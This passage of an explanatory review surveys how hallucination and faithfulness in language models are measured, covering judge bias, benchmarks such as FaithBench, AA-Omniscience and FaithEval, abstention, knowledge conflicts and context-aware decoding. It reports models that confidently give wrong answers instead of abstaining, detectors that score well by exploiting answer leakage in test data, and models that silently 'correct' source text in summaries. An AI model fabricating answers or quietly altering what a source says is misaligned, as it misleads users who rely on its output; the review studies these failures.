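With GPT-5's figures, a model that is unfaithful in 5% of its responses would appear to fail 29% of the time, and one that is unfaithful in 15% would appear to fail 33% of the time. The better model still ranks higher, but its failure rate appears only four points lower when it is really a third of the other's, and both apparent rates are far above the true ones. Such scores are therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a user will see an error.

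Even the ranking is reliable only if the judges make mistakes equally often on every model's answers, and they may not. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, which is almost as large as the four-point gap above. Using several judges reduces this bias, but the current panel includes models from Google and OpenAI and none from Anthropic or xAI, whose models are also on the leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues, however, saw little sign of bias in a similar test, in which OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each ranked the other first.

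The newer test responses may also be harder to judge. The three original judges had macro-F1 scores of about 70 on the responses Jacovi and colleagues used, but only 53 to 60 on the newer ones when given the original prompt. The two sets differ in other ways, but the drop is consistent with better models making fewer obvious mistakes and leaving mostly subtle ones.

### Documents made from known facts

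A different solution is to avoid judges altogether. The researcher starts with a list of invented facts, such as the names, dates and prices in a set of contracts, and has a program or a language model write documents that contain them. Simple software can then check the answers of the model being tested against the list. The RIKER benchmark uses this method. Since the facts are invented, the model can't get them right from memory. The researcher can also ask about something deliberately left out of the documents, in which case the only right answer is that the information isn't there.

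The step from facts to documents is the weak point, because a language model may leave out a fact, change it or state it twice. *MiniCheck*, which generates documents to train its checker, shows how much care this step needs. For each fact, GPT-4 first writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the fact that Marrick moved to Hull in 1985, these might be "Marrick moved to Hull in the year it launched its first digital gauge" and "The first digital gauge went on sale in 1985". GPT-4 then writes one document that contains both sentences and another that lacks one of them. The second document should not support the fact, but another sentence in it may still imply the missing information, so GPT-4 has to check each case. This check is easier than judging a finished document because the texts being compared are much shorter.

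The method works best for questions with short answers. A free-form summary can use many wordings and add claims that aren't on any list, so scoring it still requires a judge or a person. Invented contracts are also likely to have fewer contradictions, missing pages and unexplained abbreviations than real ones, so a high score on them may not carry over to a company's actual files.

### How well people agree

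Researchers test all these measures against human judgments, but people also disagree about faithfulness. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Wang and colleagues had three people check each summary in two collections, and alpha was 0.51 for one collection and 0.34 for the other. Among the datasets that Laban and colleagues combined, agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.80 on a similar scale.

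Annotators seem to agree more when they judge smaller units and have better instructions. For FActScore, pairs of annotators gave the same label to 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model. These percentages include agreement by chance, so they look better than alpha scores would. The task was also easier, because each annotator had to look up one small claim about a person rather than judge a whole summary.

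*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that annotators agree less when they have to separate out borderline cases. Its 11 annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, marked errors in summaries by ten language models. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", they could label a passage "benign", if it added something true or sensible that readers might welcome, or "questionable", if people could reasonably disagree about it. Agreement (alpha) was 0.748 for clear cases but fell to 0.58 when questionable passages counted as a separate category. Both figures were calculated after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

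The choice of label can change how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but seventh when benign ones counted too, because it often added background information. The claim that Hull is a port is a typical example of such information. Maynez and colleagues would have accepted it if it improved the summary, but a FACTS judge might reject the whole response because of it.

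### FaithBench and the hard cases

The most quoted result from FaithBench is that even the best detectors were right only about half the time. Twelve detectors had balanced accuracies between 44.91% and 57.65%, and GPT-4 Turbo was the best. These low scores partly reflect the test set, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult summaries. They ran five popular detectors on the summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and kept the articles on which the detectors disagreed most. When detectors disagree, some of them must be wrong, so those five were bound to do badly. But detectors that weren't used in the selection, such as the MiniCheck models, also scored between 50% and 56%, so the selection doesn't fully explain the result.

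Tamber and colleagues later tested detectors on the same collection without the benign and questionable cases. The best detector reached 68.8%, so part of the earlier failure came from cases on which people also disagree. On more ordinary summaries, the best judges exceed 80%. A detector may therefore be good enough to catch obvious errors in a large batch of documents but unreliable for judging whether a single careful summary contains a subtle mistake.

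Before FaithJudge's judge model grades a summary, it sees other summaries of the same article on which people have marked and explained the errors. With nine such examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. It still passed 74 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted hallucinations and rejected 27 of the 203 consistent ones. The method suits a leaderboard, where every model summarizes the same articles, so people need to annotate example summaries of each article only once. It doesn't work for a contract that a user has just uploaded, because nobody has marked errors in summaries of that contract.

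### Test data that gives away the answer

A detector can also score well without detecting hallucination. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put the answer in the prompt. In HaluEval, for example, the input contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The two differ in wording, so a method can learn to tell them apart by style.

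To measure the problem, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a simple comparison of the words in the two answers and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The word comparison scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Their own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in its usual form, but 0.62 when they had the model write its answers freely.

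Most of the 22 methods don't compare an answer with a source. They look for signs of hallucination in the numbers inside the model as it writes, so we can't infer much about HHEM or the FACTS judges from the results. RAGTruth is a dataset of answers written from supplied passages, in which people have marked the errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, which is close to guessing (although their table also lists one at 0.39 and another at 0.78). Comparing the text with its source evidently finds these errors much better. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o compared RAGTruth summaries with their articles and had a balanced accuracy of up to 85.1%.

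*PARALLAX* reports a more hopeful result on HaluBench, where models write answers freely. DRIFT and an older method, SAPLMA, both scored 0.91. But a judge model produced HaluBench's labels, so a high score means agreement with that judge, not with people. The simple word comparison also scored 0.77, which suggests that differences in wording still gave some clues to the labels.

### Faithfulness or obedience

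Another objection to tests such as FACTS Grounding is that they partly measure whether a model follows instructions. Every FACTS prompt tells the model to use only the document. A model that adds that Hull is a port may have read the profile correctly but ignored the instruction, whereas one that reports 80 employees has misread the text or overridden it. Both responses fail, and the score doesn't show which error occurred. A model could therefore move up the leaderboard by learning to add less, without getting better at reading.

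Misreading a source and adding background information to it are errors with different remedies. A firmer instruction or a reward for leaving things out might stop the additions, but correcting the misreading requires a model that reads better. For many users the distinction makes no difference, because a summary of a witness statement, for example, must avoid both errors. Telling the model to use only the source makes the test fairer, since it could otherwise reasonably assume that background information is welcome.

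A test could separate them by running each prompt with and without the instruction, or by publishing separate counts of contradictions and additions. Some of the original FACTS judges already label each sentence as contradictory or unsupported, but the leaderboard combines the two into a single failure.

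## Do models know when they do not know?

The guessing theory predicts that models have an internal signal separating facts they have learned from facts they haven't. Researchers have looked for this signal inside models and have also given models thousands of hard questions that they were allowed to decline.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second program that breaks each list into recurring patterns called *features*, many of which correspond to something a person can recognize. They gave small models from Google's Gemma 2 family the names of athletes, films, cities and songs. Some features were active mainly on names the model could recall facts about, and others mainly on names it couldn't.

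Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features to see whether the model used them. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the model decline questions about people it knew. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features came from the base model, yet changing them also affected refusals in the chat version. Post-training apparently connected "I don't know" to a signal that next-word training had already produced. The guessing theory depends on something like this being possible.

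Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Features for declining to answer are active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, other features suppress them and the model answers. Haiku correctly gives basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, but it declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin because the name is unfamiliar and the refusal features stay active.

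The researchers could make Haiku hallucinate by intervening in this mechanism. When they strengthened the features for a known answer, or weakened those for an unknown name or a refusal, it replied fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The same error can happen without any intervention when a name is familiar but the model can't recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper written by three other people. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal. This would also help explain why invented references so often list well-published researchers as authors.

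So a model can have a working signal for unfamiliar names and still fabricate, because it can recognize a person's name without knowing a particular fact about them. But this evidence comes from a few prompts to one model, and Anthropic says its tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tries.

### A test that allows abstention

A test of how models use such signals in practice has to let them decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them so that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. Each question had one short answer, such as a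 name, date or number.

Models answer without documents or search, so the test measures recall. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge model sorts the replies into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstained ($a$). One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

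Three measures come from these counts:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, which is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed with a confidence threshold of 0.5. But the prompt doesn't state the threshold, so what counts as "confident" can differ between models.

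At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. The three were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4, and the best score was 4.8.

The next table compares some of the launch results with those of two newer models on the first version of the test. The newer models' figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The share of all questions answered wrongly and the two approximate scores are calculated from the other figures.

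| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42 |

GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies at launch, but it guessed so often that it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Haiku 4.5 also gave more wrong answers than right ones, despite having the lowest hallucination rate, because it recalled so few facts. Within a year, OpenAI's best model had improved at both recall and abstention, but when it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of abstaining.

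GPT-6 Astra gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Argon, but it also gave more right answers, so their net scores are almost the same.

### Two ways to score 46

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1. The company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, revised those that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, and models score 2 points lower on it on average.

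Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first that autumn with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Since its net score was 46, it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions, which leaves about 10% for abstentions and partial answers.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It wasn't among the top three, so its net score can't have been much above 46. A score of 46 with that hallucination rate means that Argon got about 48% of the questions right and 2% wrong, and abstained on nearly all the rest. (If its score was lower, its accuracy was lower too, but the share of wrong answers would still be between 2% and 3% unless the accuracy was very low.)

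On these figures, about three in four of Fable's answers were right, compared with about 24 in 25 of Argon's. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable would lead by 68 points to 48. If each wrong answer lost three points, as it would with a threshold of 0.75, Argon would lead by about 42 to 2.

The questions are deliberately hard, so neither model would make errors or abstain this often in ordinary use.

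### What the hallucination rate measures

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not get right. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering partially. It is easy to misread as a share of all questions. Carbon's rate of 11%, for example, means that it gave wrong answers to between 4% and 5% of all questions.

News reports have misstated these figures. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) wrongly presents Carbon's rate as the share of factual questions on which it hallucinates. The 4.2% figure also differs from Artificial Analysis's figure for Carbon and is close to the one for Argon. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Argon has the lower rate.

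The hallucination rate can mislead even readers who know its definition, because it can rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%. This partly explains why Fable's rate, about 69%, is so much higher than Argon's, but Fable also gave about ten times as many wrong answers as Argon.

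### Invented items and obscure ones

A common way to test abstention is to ask about something that doesn't exist, but this may make models look better than they are. A side experiment in *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long conversations, compared questions about invented artworks and research papers with questions about real but obscure ones. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists and hung in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Both groups used the same templates, with 50 questions of each type.

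The models were more likely to abstain on the invented titles and tended to guess on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because an invented title matches nothing consistent in the training text, while an obscure one has a few mentions there. Those mentions make an answer seem possible but are not enough to supply it, and a guess has some chance of being right.

That explanation fits the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where partial familiarity can suppress a refusal. But Fan and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so the link between the two findings is only plausible. If the explanation is right, a model would be more likely to guess a founding year for Marrick Gauges if the firm appeared twice in its training text than if it never appeared.

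People often ask about small companies, minor court cases and little-cited papers, but they rarely ask about things that don't exist unless someone has misled them or they have misremembered a name. A model that passes a test with invented names may therefore still fabricate answers when its users most need it to abstain.

### Wrong answers about facts a model can recall

The guessing theory is mainly about facts a model lacks. But models also get facts wrong that they can state correctly when asked differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *semantic illusion*, a term from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on ...", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

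Kim and colleagues asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions without supplying any text. When a model got one wrong, they reworded the question without adding hints, changed the instructions and changed the settings for picking tokens. They sorted the questions by the resulting answers, first with instructions that only asked for an answer, and then with an added instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. The table gives each category as a share of the questions the models first got wrong, using about ten wordings.

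| Result across all the variations | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Never right, never uncertain | 36% | 4% |

The first row suggests that most of the errors weren't due to missing knowledge. But "right at least once" is a low standard. For a typical question in this group, Gemma was right with only 17% of the wordings and Llama with 13%. Luck could account for some of these correct answers, since a model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing right has about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tries. The results were fairly stable when the researchers changed the settings for picking tokens, with 85% agreement for Llama, which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation.

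A user who gets a wrong answer can't benefit much from this hidden knowledge, because they can't tell which wording will produce the right one. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar with artificial biographies, where the facts were in the weights but questions did not elicit them.

The other two rows give more support to the view that training can teach abstention. When the researchers allowed "I don't know", the model was always wrong and never uncertain in only 4% of the errors. This figure also makes the model look better than it may be, because expressing uncertainty once, under any of the variations, was enough to remove a question from that group. In ordinary use, the model might still have given a confident wrong answer to such a question most of the time.

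The first row also does not rule out an effect of permission to abstain on semantic illusions, because a question stayed in that row if the model was right even once, however often it said "I don't know" under the other variations.

Kim and colleagues also reran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only about 4% of the errors that persisted under every wording. Of the signals these methods use, the numbers inside the model were the best guide to the persistent errors and the model's own words were the worst, so a model can contain evidence that an answer is doubtful without expressing any doubt.

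### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Much better models also fail inconsistently on questions well within their abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, uses 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Others involve simple arithmetic, logic or following an instruction.

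Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on a test of 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers counted a family of prompts as solved only if a model was consistently right across repeated runs and all the versions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%.

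Kelly and colleagues selected the original prompts partly because at least one of five earlier models failed on them, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results provide little evidence about recall.

The results still matter for abstention because each of the top five models solved every family in at least some attempts, so they had the ability but didn't apply it reliably. Telling a model to abstain when it lacks a fact won't prevent these errors. A program could catch some of them by asking the model several times and checking whether the answers agree, but this takes several times the compute.

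### What more reasoning changes

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often set how much of this reasoning the model does. Reasoning can help a model recover a fact it has stored or notice that an answer doesn't fit the question. If a person's birthday was never in the training text, reasoning can at best help the model recognize that it doesn't know the date.

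In the experiment with obscure and invented items, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially on the obscure items. DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often with reasoning. So reasoning doesn't always make a model more cautious, and the difference presumably depends on what each company's training rewarded.

Fan and colleagues also varied how much models reasoned when writing long answers to legal questions without search. The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims whose cited source didn't exist or didn't support them.

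| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Turning reasoning on helped GPT-5.2 a lot, but increasing it from low to medium made the rate worse. Opus 4.5 hardly changed. Longer reasoning tended to produce more detailed answers, which created more opportunities for error. Opus cited 734 different references at low effort and 1,073 at high effort. These models are from late 2025, but newer ones may also gain little from more effort at the top of the range. On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right at its highest setting and 67% at the next one down.

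Extra reasoning helped much less with the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam than with the text and symbolic ones. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning may only build on the mistake.

Other remedies also have side effects. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 9,448 items designed to separate missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. Methods that reduced one type of error often increased another. A single hallucination score can hide this, because a model may improve overall while getting worse at the task a particular user cares about.

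### How much of the problem is guessing

Much of the guessing theory is right. Models have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and changing those signals changes whether a model abstains. Argon's results are the best evidence that a leading model can use such signals across a wide range of subjects. The questions were chosen to be difficult, yet about 96% of the answers it gave were correct, so its abstentions must depend on something closely related to whether it can answer.

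The results don't show how Google achieved this, so they can't confirm that a change in rewards was responsible. The experiment by Wei, Yang and colleagues is better evidence about the cause because it changed only the reward. Google's approach may also have reduced accuracy, since Argon's accuracy on the first version of the test was 5 points below that of an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some of that gap could come from questions that Argon declined to answer but would have got right.

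Fable 5.1 had the best recall of any model in the rankings. Although it was prompted to abstain unless confident, it gave a wrong answer on about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. It may have had no reliable signal of whether it knew those answers, or it may have had one that it wasn't trained to use. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, though Argon's performance makes the second more plausible.

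Developers now have somewhat more reason to train models to abstain. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis includes the test in its general ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and the hallucination rate for 5%. Kalai and colleagues had asked for this kind of change, though accuracy still has twice the weight.

The theory is weaker on errors where the model has some relevant knowledge. A familiar name can keep the model from refusing a question even though it lacks the fact requested. The model can also answer incorrectly despite having the fact. Better rewards might reduce both kinds of error, but the model would have to learn to judge whether it can recall a particular fact correctly, which is harder than recognizing a name.

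On the view that models should read sources, abstention is most useful as a signal to search. If a system searched only when its model declined to answer from memory, a system built on Argon would search for about half of these questions and answer about 2% of them wrongly from memory. A system built on Fable would search much less often but answer about 22% wrongly from memory. Always searching would avoid relying on the model's judgment of its own memory, but the model would still have to use what the search found.

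## What happens when the text contradicts the model's memory

Models have the most trouble using text that contradicts their memory. Researchers call this contradiction a *knowledge conflict*. In the standard experiment, they first ask a model a question without a text and record its answer. They then ask again with a text that contains a different answer, and count how often the model gives the text's answer, its original answer or something else.

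Suppose a model answers from memory that Marrick Gauges began in 1982. A researcher supplies an article that gives 1978 and asks again. The model may now follow the article and answer "1978", or repeat "1982" from memory. How often each happens depends on how the researcher writes the article and words the question, which is probably why the early studies disagreed.

### The early findings

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a passage with another name (*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, 2021). Jeripity Venkata reports that the models still gave the answer from memory about 47% of the time (*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, 2026). Jian Xie and colleagues instead used fluent passages written to support a different answer (*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, 2023), and Jeripity Venkata reports that models followed these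 about 96% of the time. But when the models got passages for both answers, they favored the one that agreed with their memory.

Details left over from the original text may explain the gap. If an article gives 1974 as the year Marrick began and mentions its tenth anniversary in 1984, changing only the first date leaves a contradiction that a rewritten article wouldn't have. Jeripity Venkata offers this kind of explanation but didn't test it. An experiment in *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives it some support. When they replaced a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens on the same false claim, all 31 models followed the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

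*ClashEval* (2024) separated cases where only the text was right from cases where only the model's memory was right. A model that trusted every text equally would have the same figure in both columns of this table.

| Model | Followed the text when only the text was right | Followed the text when only memory was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86% | 49% |
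| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |

All five models followed correct texts more often than false ones, so they weren't simply copying the text they were given. Claude Opus and GPT-4o used correct texts equally well, but GPT-4o accepted about twice as many false ones.

### Memory strength, plausibility and wording

More recent studies have examined what determines whether a model follows the text or its memory. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 facts, such as who directed a film, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact appeared in training. For each fact, the models got one sentence with a false answer. In one condition, the sentence came with the question. In another, the model had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation. In a third, used for 100 of the facts, the model was warned that the document might contain errors and told to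 use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | False sentence with the question | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
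| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

Memory strength mattered most after the models had given an answer. They then kept well-known facts more often than obscure ones, although the difference was tiny for Gemini. The prompt's instructions mattered much more. When told to use only the document, all the models followed its false sentence almost every time.

Without a text, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the 98% figure includes many cases in which the false sentence replaced one wrong answer with another. The results also depended on how the conflict was created. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time when the same message also said "You said" followed by its earlier answer, but 84% of the time when the earlier answer was a real turn in the conversation.

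Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the plausibility of the text. One of their questions was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributes the grooves to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a passage attributing them to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party is an implausible one. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly.

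GPT-5.2 therefore looks far easier to mislead than GPT-5.5 did in the other study, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Sun and colleagues took their questions from collections in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer, and their plausible passages from real sources. Changing an answer in response to such a passage may be reasonable, even though it breaks the instruction. Jeripity Venkata picked false answers at random from the same category, and some were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

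When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with passages that contradicted its memory in implausible ways than with passages that agreed with it. Conflict had little effect when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, which suggests that the model could find the relevant sentence but its memory still affected the answer.

The wording of the question can affect a model's answer as much as the text does. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Replacing the question with the start of a sentence, such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question made one small model follow the false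 statement 93% of the time instead of 29%, but made many others follow it less often.

Larger models in that study generally relied more on memory, partly because several of the smallest couldn't name the author of a single book in the test. Of the two possible answers, they could give only the one in the text. Post-training had no consistent effect. It made Alibaba's Qwen3 models rely less on memory and Mistral's Ministral-3 Instruct models rely more on it. With so much variation, it makes little sense to conclude from one prompt that a model generally favors its memory or the text.

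A strong memory can override the text even when the two don't contradict each other. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and ask whether this is Einstein or Fermi. A model may pick Einstein because his name often appears with the theory. On 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, error rates in one version of the test ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of these errors despite answering correctly when asked about the relevant fact alone.

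### FaithEval

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of faithfulness to difficult texts. It has 4,900 problems of three kinds, and every prompt tells the model to use only the supplied text.

About 2,400 problems have texts that lack the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". In one, the text gives figures for how people in Dallas commuted in 2015, but the question is about 2009. Another 1,500 combine documents that give different answers, such as two names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*, and the model should reply "conflict". The remaining 1,000 are multiple-choice science questions, each with a long text supporting a false answer. For example, one passage says that wood is magnetic, and the model should give this as the reason a branch floats.

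Ming and colleagues tested 18 chat models released by September 2024. Every model scored lower on the texts without an answer than on the original texts, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium fell the most, from 75.8% to 7.4%. Scores varied most on the conflicting documents, where the GPT-4 models averaged 89% and the Phi-3 models 6%.

On the science questions, GPT-4o gave the true answer 96.3% of the time without a text. When given a text that supported a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the answer counted as correct changed from the true one to the false one. People found the expected answer in a sample of the texts with 95% accuracy, so the texts weren't too obscure to follow.

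Ming and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't necessarily more faithful. That is true across the whole set of models, but within a family, size did help on texts without an answer, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 10.3 points higher than its much smaller version. A larger model has more facts in memory that can contradict a text, but it may also be better at following the instruction to ignore them.

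Newer models may be much better at following that instruction. The five models in Jeripity Venkata's study almost always followed a false document when told to use nothing else. But those documents were single sentences about films, books and people, and few contradicted anything as basic as why wood floats. FaithEval's long passages are a harder test, and GPT-5.2's difficulty with implausible passages suggests the problem hasn't disappeared.

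The instructions that help with bad texts can also reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer "conflict" if sources disagreed lowered its accuracy on ordinary, consistent texts from 90% to 85%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about two points.

### Corrections that nobody asked for

A model can also override a text while summarizing it, even when no question draws attention to the disputed fact. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarize the essay might write that he was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary would be true but unfaithful, and a teacher who read only the summary would miss the student's mistake.

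To measure how often models silently correct a text, Li and colleagues planted false names, places and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarize them. They counted a silent correction when the original detail reappeared in the summary and the planted one did not. GPT-4o corrected 5.35% of the planted errors, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini corrected 2.81%. Among Llama models, the rate rose from 1.9% with one billion parameters to 4.8% with eight billion.

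These rates look low partly because summaries leave out most details. GPT-4o's summaries included neither the original nor the planted detail 83% of the time. When at least one appeared, it was the original alone in about a third of cases. For details central to the text, GPT-4o silently corrected 20.5% of all planted errors and kept 24.3%.

The corrections depended heavily on how believable the errors were. The figures above are for replacements chosen by adding random noise to a word's numerical representation and taking the nearest match. When a language model chose a suitable replacement, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein, GPT-4o corrected only 7.0% of central details and kept 58.6%. Errors that fit the text are therefore more likely to remain in the summary, which makes it more faithful but less useful to a reader who hopes the model will notice mistakes.

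Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are less likely to correct a text from memory, but their results are mixed. When summarizing, OpenAI's o1 corrected 3.9% of the errors in the text, while o4-mini, also a reasoning model, had the highest rate of any model tested, at 7.7%. The original prompt was only "Summarize the given text", which doesn't specify whether to preserve mistakes. A short instruction to use only the given text and no inner knowledge roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

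### Context-aware decoding

Instructions leave the model's calculations unchanged, so some researchers have tried to intervene more directly. *Context-aware decoding*, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed, changes how a program picks each token. It computes the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the supplied text and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference. If $c$ is the text, $x$ is the question plus the answer so far, and $y$ is a possible next token, the new probability is

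$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;p(y\mid c,x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid c,x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The ratio in brackets is above 1 for tokens that the text makes more likely and below 1 for those it makes less likely. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and at $\alpha=0$ there is no adjustment.

Suppose a model's only possible answers to the question about Marrick are "1978", from the article, and "1982", from memory. The article raises the probability of "1978" from 0.1 to 0.4, so "1982" is still more likely. With $\alpha=1$, the adjustment makes "1978" more likely.

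| | "1978" (article) | "1982" (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the article | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability with the article | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Adjusted score | $0.4\times(0.4/0.1)=1.6$ | $0.6\times(0.6/0.9)=0.4$ |
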